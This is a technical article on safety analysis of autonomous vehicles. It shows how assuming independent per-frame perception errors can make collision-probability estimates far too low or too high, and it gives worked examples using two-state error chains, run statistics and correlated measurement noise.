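# How Assuming Independent Perception Errors Distorts Failure Probabilities in Closed-Loop Control

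## Per-frame error rates and the probability of an unsafe trajectory

A closed-loop control system, such as a thermostat, is a machine whose actions change what it senses next. Self-driving cars, drones and taxiing aircraft are harder cases because they rely on a perception system, usually a neural network that turns camera images or laser scans into estimates such as "stationary car, 30 metres ahead". The network produces a new estimate many times a second, and some are wrong. Testers can measure the error rate by running the network on labelled images and counting its mistakes. But a safety engineer needs the probability that a whole drive ends in a collision, and usually calculates it from the error rate by multiplication.

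Multiplying per-frame probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't change the chance of a mistake on any other. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that fails on one will often fail on the next. Multiplying anyway can make the estimated collision probability too low by many orders of magnitude or, in other set-ups, several times too high.

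### A car that has to brake

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four parts. A sensor observes the true state of the world, a perception network turns the sensor reading into an estimate, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics (the physics of the vehicle) produce a new state, which the sensor then observes. One pass through this loop is a frame. The system's course over n frames is a trajectory.

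*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a case study in how to argue that a driving system is safe, uses the example of a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. The system works at 10 frames a second, so the car covers 1.1 metres between frames. Its detector has to report the stopped car so that its controller can brake. A comfortable stop from that speed takes at most 55 frames. A physics calculation and simulation showed that, in the worst case, losing the brakes for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, is enough to make the collision unavoidable. The detector, a network that finds objects in laser scans, missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes. Rounded, the example has n = 55 frames, a per-frame error rate p of 0.05, and a crash if the detector misses five critical frames in a row.

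Because the loop is closed, a missed frame also affects the frames after it. The car fails to slow down, so by the next frame it is closer and faster than it would have been, and the detector gets a different image.

### From one frame to a whole trajectory

Suppose first that a single wrong frame anywhere in the approach would be fatal. The car then survives only if all n frames are right. If errors are independent, this has probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05 and n = 55, that is 0.94.

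Now suppose that k given frames must all be wrong for the trajectory to be unsafe. The probability is p^k, which for five frames at p = 0.05 is about one in 3.2 million. The chance of five straight misses somewhere in the 55 frames is higher, because the run could begin at many points. Both calculations use the same detector and differ only in the physics and the controller.

Both kinds of product appear in the literature. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund et al., 2020) analyses a car that brakes as soon as any one frame places an obstacle within a set distance. The number of frames that fit into the buffer between that distance and the last point at which braking still works is k, which equals the buffer's length times the frame rate, divided by the speed, rounded down. A buffer of 5.6 metres gives the example car its five frames.

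Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, have a case where every frame has to go right. A car approaches a pedestrian at full speed and has ten frames in which to stop. In each of the first nine the classifier must output either "pedestrian" or "other object", since both labels make the controller slow down, and it does so with probability 12/15. In the tenth it must output "pedestrian", with probability 10/15. The product (12/15)^9 × 10/15 is 0.0895, so the car stops in time on about 9% of approaches. (The paper prints the result as 0.895, apparently a slipped decimal point.)

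Raising p to a power also magnifies any error in it, so doubling p multiplies p^5 by 32. Salay and colleagues' full system becomes dangerous only if it misses in at least 14 of the 55 frames. Assuming independence and a cautious upper limit of 0.067 for p, they calculate that the probability of this in ordinary scenes is at most about 1 in 90,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 test frames, which raised the upper limit on p to 0.110 and the bound on the probability of danger to about 1 in 490.

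### Why engineers multiply

Per-frame error rates are convenient because benchmarks for object detection mostly score frames one at a time, so developers already have them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar convenience as an advantage of its method, which starts from a confusion matrix that developers routinely compute. This table counts, for each true state, how often the network gives each possible output. It converts easily into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Badithela and colleagues point out that existing software can analyse Markov chains with billions of states.

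Multiplying per-frame error rates also greatly reduces the testing needed. Salay and colleagues needed fewer than 1,600 frames to reach their bounds. To confirm directly that an event happens less than once in 90,000 approaches, a tester would have to watch a few hundred thousand approaches to stopped cars without seeing it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) applies the same reasoning to sensors instead of frames. If separate sensing systems fail almost independently of each other, about 10^5 examples are enough to support an error probability of 10^-9, where direct testing would take about 10^9. Independence is easier to defend there, since different kinds of sensor fail for different physical reasons, than in the example car, where one detector looks at the same obstacle 55 times.

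### Three assumptions that go by similar names

The strongest assumption is that errors are independent, with the same p in every frame. Under this assumption, distance has no effect on p, although a car 60 metres away covers fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points than one at 10 metres. Trackers, which link detections over time to follow individual objects, often assume a constant detection probability of this kind. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) compares this assumption with annotated videos of pedestrians and reports a poor fit, because the chance of detection depends on how much of the person is visible and on the other people in the scene.

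A weaker assumption is that errors are independent *given the current true state*. In this memoryless perception model, each state has its own error rate, which earlier outputs and lasting conditions do not affect. Păsăreanu and colleagues used it to analyse TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a taxiway. For each true position, their model assigns a probability to each possible estimate, and at every step it draws a new estimate from that distribution.

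Errors can still cluster in such a model. If the detector is weak at long range and the car spends twenty frames at long range, the misses will come close together. But the model leaves out anything that lasts for more than one frame and is not part of the state. Păsăreanu and colleagues name lighting, weather and temporary sensor failures as reasons why one position can produce many different images. Their model in effect redraws all of these at each step, as if sunlight could come and go several times a second. They acknowledge that they assume images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they describe relaxing this assumption as important future work.

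Memoryless models remain common. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses a detect-then-brake loop in which the detector's output depends only on the current state. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), the environment is a fresh random draw at every step. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives each new measurement a detection probability that depends on the hazard's position relative to the robot.

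The remaining option is to let the chance of an error depend on whether the previous frame was wrong, usually with a two-state chain that switches between "correct" and "wrong" with fixed probabilities. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used such a chain to make vehicles disappear from a simulated car's view. They could set the share of time a vehicle was missing separately from the average length of each disappearance. In its basic form, the chain doesn't take the driving state into account, so its error probabilities are the same when the other car is 60 metres away as when it is 10 metres away. It also gives every error the same chance of ending in the next frame, whether the cause is a passing glint or the colour of the other car's paint.

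Assuming that errors are independent given the state is weaker than assuming they are independent outright. But for the braking car, both assumptions imply that once the distance is known, a miss in frame 12 gives no information about whether frame 13 is also a miss. Representing that dependence requires the two-state chain or a richer model.

### Why consecutive frames fail together

Most conditions that make an image hard to interpret change little in a tenth of a second. For example, Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, and an aircraft that starts to taxi at dusk will not get a bright image in the next frame. Piazzoni and colleagues mention sun glare, shadows, and dark surfaces that reflect little laser light. A parked van that hides a pedestrian from a car will keep hiding them until the pedestrian or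 the car has moved far enough.

Salay and colleagues argue that rain disturbs each frame separately, so they would treat errors within a rainy drive as independent. They contrast this with a reflective car body, which causes the same trouble in every frame. Their argument seems right for individual raindrops, but rain also raises the error rate for the whole drive. They concede that their calculation fails for unusual-looking cars, where a miss in one frame probably means misses in all later frames.

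Motro and Ghosh (2019) make the most explicit case for persistence in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. They argue that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and they show a recording in which a laser-based detector loses a distant black car for three frames and then detects it again. Suppose the tracker had put the probability that the car exists at 99.9%, and the detector misses 5% of the time. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a real car three times in a row is 1 in 8,000. This is lower than the 1-in-1,000 probability that there was never a car, so the tracker's probability that the car exists falls to 0.11. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 0.875. The independence assumption can therefore cause errors in the vehicle's own tracking as well as in the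 safety calculation. They built persistence into a tracker, and it performed better with all three detectors they tried, which is indirect evidence that misses do persist.

Some misses last only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines these misses, in which the object is detected in the frames immediately before and after. Because the study selects only such cases, it shows that they exist but gives little evidence about their share of all misses.

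### Persistence, bursts and the tolerated gap

Persistence, written a, is the probability that a frame is wrong given that the previous frame was wrong. If errors are independent, a equals p. A burst is a run of consecutive wrong frames. If each wrong frame is followed by another with probability a, a burst lasts exactly m frames with probability a^(m−1) × (1 − a), and its mean length is 1/(1 − a). For the example car, independent errors give a = 0.05 and an average burst of 1.05 frames. With a = 0.9, the average burst lasts ten frames, or one second, and the per-frame error rate can still be 5%.

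The tolerated gap, k, is the number of consecutive wrong frames that makes the trajectory unsafe. It depends on the controller and the physics, and designers can change it. The example car has k = 5. Salay and colleagues' full system adds a tracker that keeps a lost object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, which raises k from 5 to 14. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the same figures. Salay and colleagues count 14 misses anywhere in the approach, which is cautious because two separate groups of nine would do no harm. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a warning system that switches on only after a minimum number of consecutive detections and off only after a minimum number of consecutive frames without one. False alarms also have a tolerated gap. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril,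 Buerkle and colleagues (2022) found from recordings of German motorway traffic that a phantom obstacle has to last for more than a second to have noticeable consequences, so at 10 frames a second k would be a little over ten.

An estimate is optimistic if the computed failure probability is below the true one, and pessimistic if it is above. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who call the sensor data "certainly not independent", work out how optimistic p^k can be. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together, in which case the true failure probability is at least the product of the per-frame error rates. It is highest when the detector either sees the obstacle in every frame or misses it in every frame, and it then equals the error rate of a single frame (the smallest one, if the rates differ). For the example car, the failure probability can be anywhere from one in 3.2 million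 to one in 20, a factor of 160,000. A detector that misses each car 5% of the time gets the same score on a test set as one that never detects 5% of cars.

In Badithela and colleagues' pedestrian example, assuming independence leads to the opposite error. Under that assumption, the car fails to stop on 91% of approaches. If the classifier instead picked one label and kept it for all ten frames, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian" and would fail on only 33% of approaches, so assuming independence would overstate the failure probability by a factor of nearly three.

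A raw per-frame error rate p can make an estimate pessimistic for a reason unrelated to dependence, because it counts errors that could never matter. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) scored errors on two public driving data sets by how much braking or steering they would demand, and 65% to 93% fell below the chosen thresholds. Counting only the errors that matter fixes this problem, but it doesn't explain why, with p held fixed, longer bursts of errors make some closed-loop systems more dangerous and others safer.

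## On-or-off errors: exact failure probabilities with and without persistence

The two-state error chain that Piazzoni and colleagues used is enough to show why burst length has these opposite effects. It treats every frame as right or wrong, so a detector either reports the stopped car or misses it. A distance estimate that is slightly too long or too short needs different mathematics. The chain's failure probabilities have exact formulas.

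### The third probability

Besides the error rate p and the persistence a, the chain needs the onset probability b, which is the chance that a frame is wrong given that the previous one was correct. Once p and a have values, b has only one possible value, because over a long recording bursts have to start as often as they end. A burst starts wherever a wrong frame follows a correct one, which happens on a share (1 − p)b of frames. It ends wherever a correct frame follows a wrong one, on a share p(1 − a). Setting the two equal gives

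b = p(1 − a)/(1 − p).

The example uses p = 0.05, a = 0.8 and a trajectory of n = 100 frames, which lasts ten seconds at 10 frames a second. These values give b = 0.05 × 0.2/0.95 = 0.0105. After a wrong frame, the next is wrong four times in five, and after a correct frame it is wrong about one time in 95. Bursts last five frames on average and the correct stretches between them last 95, so 5% of frames are wrong, which matches p. If a = p, the formula also gives b = p, and the errors are independent.

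*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) studies machine parts that fail and return to service, and one of its proofs gives a useful way to picture the chain. Before each frame, one of three things happens. With probability b the frame is wrong whatever came before it, with probability 1 − a it is correct whatever came before it, and with probability a − b it repeats the previous result. When a frame doesn't repeat, its chance of being wrong is b/(b + 1 − a), which equals p. The chain therefore behaves like a detector that copies its last result most of the time and occasionally makes a fresh, independent draw at the original error rate.

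In the worked case the copying probability is 0.789, so a 100-frame trajectory contains about 22 fresh draws on average, compared with 100 if errors were independent.

### When one wrong frame is fatal

The trajectory is safe only if all n frames are correct. The first is correct with probability 1 − p, and each later one, given that the frame before it was correct, with probability 1 − b. The probability of no error is therefore

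(1 − p)(1 − b)^(n−1).

In the worked case with persistent errors, the probability of no error is 0.95 × 0.98947^99 = 0.95 × 0.3508 = 0.333, so the trajectory fails with probability 0.667. If errors are independent, the probability of no error is 0.95^100 = 0.0059, and the trajectory fails with probability 0.994.

Assuming independence overestimates the failure probability here by a factor of about 1.5. Safe trajectories are 56 times more common with persistent errors than with independent ones. A trajectory contains five wrong frames on average in both cases, but persistence concentrates them in fewer trajectories. Since one wrong frame is enough to cause failure, fewer trajectories fail. Counting fresh draws gives nearly the same probability of a safe trajectory under persistence, since 0.95^22 is about 0.32.

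### When it takes five in a row

Now suppose the trajectory becomes unsafe only when five consecutive frames are wrong, as for the braking car. We then need to know how often an unbroken series of a given length occurs in repeated trials. Koutras attributes this question to De Moivre, who worked on games of chance in the eighteenth century. Statisticians call such a series a "success run", so a "success" in their papers is an error here.

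Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, treats success runs in independent trials as events after which the process starts afresh. *Runs in coin tossing* describes how he used this to find the probability that a run of a given length first appears at a given toss. Fu and Koutras (1994) instead used a Markov chain that tracks the length of the current run, and Koutras and Alexandrou (1995), in *Runs, Scans and Urn Model Distributions*, simplified this method. They also give a version in which each trial depends on the last, which is the two-state error chain with their α equal to 1 − a and their β equal to b. *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models* (2025) applies the method to a two-state chain to find how many runs have exactly a given length, which requires an extra state for runs that exceed that length.

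To compute the probability of at least one burst of five wrong frames, we only need to track the current number of consecutive wrong frames. From 0, this count rises to 1 with probability 0.0105 and otherwise stays at 0. From 1, 2, 3 or 4, it rises by one with probability 0.8 and drops to 0 with probability 0.2. Once the count reaches 5, the trajectory is unsafe and stays so.

The calculation starts with probability 0.95 at a count of 0 and 0.05 at a count of 1, and moves probability along frame by frame:

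| Frame | Count 0 | Count 1 | Count 2 | Count 3 | Count 4 | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | | | |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.032 | | |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 0.0256 | |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 0.00512 | 0.02048 |
| 6 | 0.94590 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 0.00512 | 0.02458 |

Each row sums to 1. The "unsafe" column jumps at frame 5 because the trajectory may have started with a wrong frame, and then grows by about 0.004 per frame. It reaches 0.041 after 10 frames, 0.100 after 25, 0.191 after 50 and 0.346 after 100.

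If errors are independent, the only transition probabilities in the same table are 0.95 and 0.05. MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* gives a recurrence for this case that is easy to check by hand. A burst of five first completes at frame n if the last five frames are wrong, the frame before them is correct, and no burst of five came earlier. Frame 5 contributes 0.05^5, and each of the other 95 frames contributes almost exactly 0.95 × 0.05^5. The total is 0.0000285, or about 1 in 35,000. Feller's approximation for long runs, which uses a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of rare events) for the number of runs, gives nearly the same result, 0.0000297.

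The true failure probability in this model is therefore about 12,000 times the estimate that assumes independence. The error rate and the detector's test-set score are the same as before. Only the number of tolerated frames has changed, but the estimate has gone from too high to far too low.

Starting from a correct frame, the average wait for the first burst of five is 239 frames, or 24 seconds, in the persistent chain and 3.4 million frames, or about 94 hours, with independent errors. In the persistent chain, a burst begins after 95 frames on average, then takes another 2.95 frames on average to either end or reach five. Since 41% of bursts (0.8^4) reach five frames, it takes 2.44 bursts on average to get one that does, which gives (95 + 2.95) × 2.44 = 239 frames.

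The counting chain's probabilities can also change from frame to frame. Koutras and Alexandrou write their matrices that way, so an engineer could let the error rate fall as the car gets closer. *Longest run for $q$-binary trials* (2026) analyzes the longest run when the success probability changes geometrically from trial to trial. This would suit a detector whose error rate shrinks by a steady factor during the approach. The question is the same, because a burst of at least k frames occurs exactly when the longest burst has at least k frames.

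Koutras and Alexandrou also cover a weaker failure condition, in which a given number of errors must fall within a short window but need not be consecutive. Many controllers probably behave more like this, since one correct detection during a run of errors may not be enough to trigger braking. The chain's state must then record which recent frames were wrong. For two wrong frames in any three consecutive frames, with n = 100, the failure probability is 0.357 under independence, compared with 0.211 if the two must be adjacent. With a = 0.8, both versions give 0.580 because persistent errors are nearly always adjacent.

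### How far off independence is

A full table isn't necessary to see which way the estimate errs. In a long trajectory, a burst that will last at least k frames starts at a given frame if the previous frame is correct, this one is wrong, and the next k − 1 are wrong too. In the chain this has probability (1 − p) × b × a^(k−1), which simplifies to p(1 − a)a^(k−1). For independent errors it is (1 − p)p^k. Dividing the one by the other gives

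[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] × (a/p)^(k−1).

A ratio above 1 means that independence is optimistic. The factor (1 − a)/(1 − p) is less than 1 for persistent errors, because longer bursts at the same p have to be rarer. Against it, (a/p)^(k−1) grows with every additional frame that the system tolerates. In the worked case the ratio is 0.21 × 16^(k−1), which comes to 0.21 at k = 1, 3.4 at k = 2 and about 13,800 at k = 5. (The exact comparison over 100 frames gave a little less, 12,000, mainly because a probability of 0.346 already includes some trajectories with more than one such burst.)

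The ratio equals 1 at

k = 1 + ln[(1 − p)/(1 − a)] / ln(a/p).

For a = 0.8 the crossing is at 1.56 frames, and it lies between 1 and 2 whenever p < a < 1 − p. With a 5% error rate, that covers every persistence from 0.05 to 0.95, or average bursts of up to two seconds. In that range, assuming independence overstates the rate of dangerous bursts only if a single wrong frame is enough to be dangerous. Above a = 0.95 the crossing rises slowly, to 2.5 at a = 0.99 and 3.3 at a = 0.999. At this error rate, raising the crossing by one frame requires bursts about 20 times longer.

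Because the factor (a/p)^(k−1) grows with k, tolerating longer gaps also helps much less than it would if errors were independent. Salay and colleagues' full system has a tracker that raises the tolerated gap from 5 to 14 frames. Over the 55 frames of the braking car's approach, with p = 0.05 and independent errors, this would cut the probability of a long enough burst from 0.000015 to about 2 × 10^-17, or by more than eleven orders of magnitude. With a = 0.8, the tracker is still worth having, but it cuts the probability only about eightfold, from 0.21 to 0.025.

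### The worst burst length

The onset rate p(1 − a)a^(k−1) also explains why longer bursts are sometimes safer. It is the number of bursts per frame, p(1 − a), times the share of bursts that last long enough to cause a failure, a^(k−1). Raising a with p fixed makes bursts longer but rarer. At first the onset rate rises because more bursts last long enough. Once almost all of them do, raising a further mainly makes bursts rarer, so the rate falls.

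To find the turning point, differentiate with respect to a. The derivative is zero when (k − 1)(1 − a) = a, that is when a = (k − 1)/k, and the mean burst length 1/(1 − a) is then exactly k. For a tolerated gap of five frames the worst persistence is 0.8, so the worked case sits right at the peak. The exact failure probabilities for p = 0.05 and n = 100 follow the same pattern:

| Persistence a | Mean burst (frames) | One wrong frame fatal | Two in a row | Five in a row |
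| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (independent) | 1.05 | 0.994 | 0.211 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.932 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.346 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.437 | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.217 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| approaching 1 | longer than the trajectory | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The columns converge as bursts become very long because, in the limit, the detector is either wrong for the whole trajectory, with probability p, or never wrong. A controller that tolerates one wrong frame then fails as often as one that tolerates four.

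When failure requires errors in five specific frames, p is also the largest possible failure probability, a limit that Vaicenavicius and colleagues worked out. But p is not an upper bound when the burst can start anywhere in the trajectory. At a = 0.8, the failure probability is 0.346, seven times as high as in the limit of permanent errors. An engineer who treats a "fully dependent" detector as the worst case, and so uses p, would underestimate the failure probability by that factor.

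If the persistence is unknown, tolerating more frames reduces the worst-case onset rate roughly in proportion to 1/k. At the worst value of a, the rate is (p/k) × (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), where the last factor is 0.41 at k = 5 and approaches 0.37 as k grows. Going from 5 tolerated frames to 14 reduces the worst-case rate threefold.

The rule that the worst bursts are as long as the tolerated gap holds for long trajectories. In a short one, the chance that the first frame already belongs to a burst matters more, and this chance doesn't fall as bursts lengthen. The expected number of bursts of at least k frames in a trajectory of n frames is

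p a^(k−1) × [1 + (n − k)(1 − a)],

which is largest at a = (k − 1)(n − k + 1)/[k(n − k)]. For k = 5 and n = 100 that gives a = 0.81, hardly different from 0.8. For k = 14 and n = 55, the braking car with its tracker, it gives 0.95, so the worst bursts average about 20 frames. If the trajectory has fewer than 2k frames there is no peak at all, and longer bursts always make things worse.

If the system switches on only when perception is working, the frame before the trajectory is always correct. At a = 0.99, this lowers the probability of any error in 100 frames from 0.098 to 0.051. Simulations that start every approach with a correct detection would therefore underestimate this risk by about half.

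### Bursts that don't end at a constant rate

*Reliability Chains* describes a generalisation of the two-state chain, the "success-runs chain", in which a run's chance of continuing depends on how long it has already lasted. A burst that has lasted two seconds is more likely to come from the other car's paint than from a passing glint, so it should be more likely to continue than a new one.

If bursts last m frames on average, then p/m bursts start per frame, and the onset rate of dangerous bursts is p/m times the share that reach k frames. For any distribution of burst lengths, the persistence that a tester measures from pairs of consecutive frames is 1 − 1/m, so the tester can learn only the average burst length from it.

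Suppose two detectors both have p = 0.05 and bursts averaging two frames, and so a measured persistence of 0.5. One follows the two-state chain. The other has many brief misses from glints and a few cars that it misses for longer, so 90% of its bursts last one frame and 10% last eleven. With a tolerated gap of five frames, 6.25% of the chain's bursts are long enough to cause failure, against 10% of the other detector's, which isn't a large difference. With a tolerated gap of ten, the shares are 0.2% and 10%, so the two-state chain underestimates the share by a factor of 51. Fitting only the persistence a to recorded frames could therefore still underestimate the failure probability, though by less than assuming independence does.

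The location of the peak doesn't depend much on the chain's constant ending probability. Suppose all bursts have length m. If m is less than k, no burst causes a failure. If m equals k, every burst does, and the failure rate is p/k. For k = 5 that is 0.01 per frame, more than twice the chain's maximum. Longer bursts also always cause a failure, but they are rarer, so the rate falls as p/m.

### What positive association settles

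Real errors won't follow the two-state chain exactly. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1967) gives a result about the direction of the error from assuming independence that doesn't require the chain.

Let X_t be 1 if frame t is wrong and 0 if it is correct. A function of these variables is non-decreasing if changing a correct frame to a wrong one never lowers its value. Examples are the number of errors, the length of the longest burst, and a function that equals 1 if frames 10 to 14 are all wrong and 0 otherwise. The variables are *associated* if every pair of non-decreasing functions of them has a covariance of zero or more, meaning that neither function tends to be low when the other is high.

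The step from this definition to failure probabilities is short. X_1 is a non-decreasing function, and so is the product X_2 × X_3 × ... × X_n, which equals 1 only if all of those frames are wrong. Since their covariance isn't negative, the probability that all n frames are wrong is at least the probability that frame 1 is wrong times the probability that the rest all are. Splitting off frame 2 in the same way, then frame 3 and so on, leads to

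P(all wrong) ≥ p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n,

where p_t is the error rate of frame t, which may differ between frames. Association survives swapping 0 and 1, so the same argument also gives

P(all correct) ≥ (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × ... × (1 − p_n).

When errors are associated, assuming independence never understates the failure probability if any single error is fatal, and never overstates it if failure requires every frame in a given set to be wrong. In the worked case, the probability that five given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.05 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.02 under the chain and 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003 under independence, which is too low by a factor of 65,536.

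Esary and colleagues show that errors in the two-state chain are associated if and only if the probabilities of staying wrong and of staying correct add up to at least 1. Here that means a ≥ b, which is equivalent to a ≥ p. Their proof uses the copying construction described above, in which each frame is a non-decreasing function of the previous frame and a fresh random draw. Independent variables are always associated, and so are non-decreasing functions of associated variables.

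The same two facts apply to many models besides the chain. Suppose a frame is wrong whenever the lasting difficulty of the scene, such as dark paint, plus noise specific to that frame, such as raindrops, exceeds a threshold. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, every X_t is a non-decreasing function of independent quantities, so the errors are associated, regardless of how much of the difficulty lasts. This gives a precise condition that supports the expectation of Vaicenavicius and colleagues that errors in neighbouring frames occur together.

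A closed loop can in principle break the condition, because a miss leaves the car closer to the obstacle, where detection is usually easier, and so can lower the chance of a later miss. The effect of a single frame is tiny. A car that stops from 40 km/h in 55 frames slows by about 2 metres per second every second, so one frame without braking puts it only about a centimetre closer by the next frame. Over a long burst of misses the effect adds up, and an engineer would have to check whether it outweighs the lasting difficulty of the scene.

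### Why the theorem leaves bursts open

For the braking car, the event that matters is five wrong frames in a row anywhere in the trajectory, which combines the two cases. It happens if all frames in the window 1 to 5 are wrong, or all in the window 2 to 6, and so on through 96 windows. Requiring every frame in a window to be wrong makes the independence assumption optimistic, while allowing any of the windows to suffice makes it pessimistic. We can't tell from association alone which effect is larger.

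In the column for two wrong frames in a row, independence gives 0.211, a chain with a = 0.8 gives 0.580, and a chain with a = 0.99 gives 0.097. The independent estimate is too low for the first chain and too high for the second, even though both chains are associated and have the same error rate. Association and p alone therefore cannot determine whether the independent estimate is too low or too high.

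The independent estimate of the probability of five errors in a row over 100 frames is far too low at every persistence in the table, but on much longer trajectories it can be too high. As a approaches 1, the failure probability tends to 0.05, however long the trajectory. With independent errors, the failure probability grows with the length of the trajectory and passes 0.05 after about 173,000 frames, nearly five hours at 10 frames a second. On longer trajectories, a detector that is blind throughout one trajectory in 20 and perfect on the rest fails less often than one with independent errors.

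Association gives an upper bound on the failure probability if the engineer knows the probability that every frame in a window is wrong. Esary and colleagues proved this for systems of components, where a "minimal cut" is a smallest set of components whose joint failure brings the system down. For the braking car, the frames are the components and the windows of five are the cuts. The probability that no window is completely wrong is at least the product, over all windows, of the probability that each window isn't completely wrong. In the worked case, a window is completely wrong with probability 0.0205, so the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^96 = 0.86.

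This bound holds but isn't tight, since the true value is 0.346. With independent errors the same bound is 0.00003, which is almost exact. The difference comes from overlapping windows. In the chain, a burst that reaches five frames lasts another four on average, so it typically fills five windows, and the bound treats them almost as five separate chances of failure. Esary and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own setting, where the bound is poor if several components can fail at the same moment. Other bounds hold under any dependence, but they are wider still.

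### Errors that alternate

If a is smaller than p, a wrong frame makes the next one less likely to be wrong, and the two basic results reverse. In the extreme case a = 0, two consecutive frames are never both wrong. With p = 0.05, the onset probability b is 0.0526, and the probability of at least one error in 100 frames is 0.9955, compared with 0.9941 for independent errors. Assuming independence therefore slightly underestimates the failure probability when one error is fatal. When failure requires two or more consecutive errors, its true probability is zero, and assuming independence overestimates it, giving 0.211 for two frames.

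An extreme version would be a camera that alternates between a long and a short exposure when the detector can use only one of them. The detector would be wrong on every other frame. A system that needs every frame to be right would always fail, and one that tolerates a single bad frame at a time would never fail.

In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan study variables for which non-decreasing functions of separate groups have zero or negative covariance, which reverses both product inequalities. Sampling without replacement is one example, because drawing a faulty item leaves fewer faulty ones for later draws.

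The alternating chain does not qualify. The correlation between frames j steps apart is (a − b)^j, so if a < b it is negative for neighbouring frames but positive for frames two steps apart. An error makes the next frame more likely to be correct, which makes the one after it more likely to be wrong. The reversal therefore has to be derived from the chain's own formulas. When a < p, the onset probability b is larger than p, so the probability of no errors in n frames, (1 − p)(1 − b)^(n−1), falls below (1 − p)^n. The probability that k given consecutive frames are all wrong, p a^(k−1), also falls below p^k.

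## Errors of size: correlated measurement noise in a feedback loop

Most of the numbers a perception system produces, such as distances and positions, are never exactly right. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a typical lane-following car, in which a neural network finds the lane markings in a camera image. The car uses these markings to calculate its sideways distance from the lane centre, and the controller uses that distance to steer. An error of 3 cm does no harm and one of 80 cm may, but there is no natural threshold between them that separates right frames from wrong ones.

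Errors of this kind can be dangerous even when detection works. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, simulated an open-source driving system that came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian on 99.2% of approaches when it used only a camera. With laser scans, it never came that close. The system detected the pedestrian about as often in both cases, and the paper attributes the failures to large errors in the pedestrian's estimated position.

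### A steering loop with persistent errors

Let x(t) be the car's true offset from the lane centre at frame t, and e(t) the error in its estimate. The controller receives x(t) + e(t) and corrects a fixed share g of it in each frame, so

x(t+1) = (1 − g)x(t) − g e(t).

Each correction leaves a fraction f = 1 − g of the offset. With g = 0.1 and 10 frames a second, an offset shrinks by about two-thirds in a second.

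The errors average zero and have variance s², so s is their typical size. To make them persist, let each error equal r times the previous one plus a fresh random amount, scaled to keep the variance at s². This is a first-order autoregressive process. The correlation between neighbouring frames is r, and between frames j steps apart it is r^j. If r = 0, the errors are uncorrelated, which also makes them independent because they are assumed below to be Gaussian (bell-curve).

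Once the loop has settled, the variance V of the offset is the same in every frame. Taking the variance of both sides of the loop equation gives

V = f²V + g²s² − 2fgC,

where C is the covariance between x(t) and e(t). If errors persist, C isn't zero, because earlier errors that resemble the present one have already moved the car. Working out the covariance one frame later gives C = r(fC − gs²), so C = −rgs²/(1 − fr). It is negative because an estimate that is too far to the right steers the car to the left. Substituting C into the equation for V gives

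V = g²s²/(1 − f²) × (1 + fr)/(1 − fr).

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent errors. The part after it equals 1 at r = 0 and grows with r, so in this loop assuming independence is optimistic for every positive correlation. For g = 0.1 and Gaussian errors, the results are:

| Correlation r | Spread (standard deviation) of the car's offset | Chance at a given moment of being more than s off centre |
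| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.23s | 0.000013 |
| 0.5 | 0.37s | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.71s | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.96s | 0.30 |
| approaching 1 | s | 0.32 |

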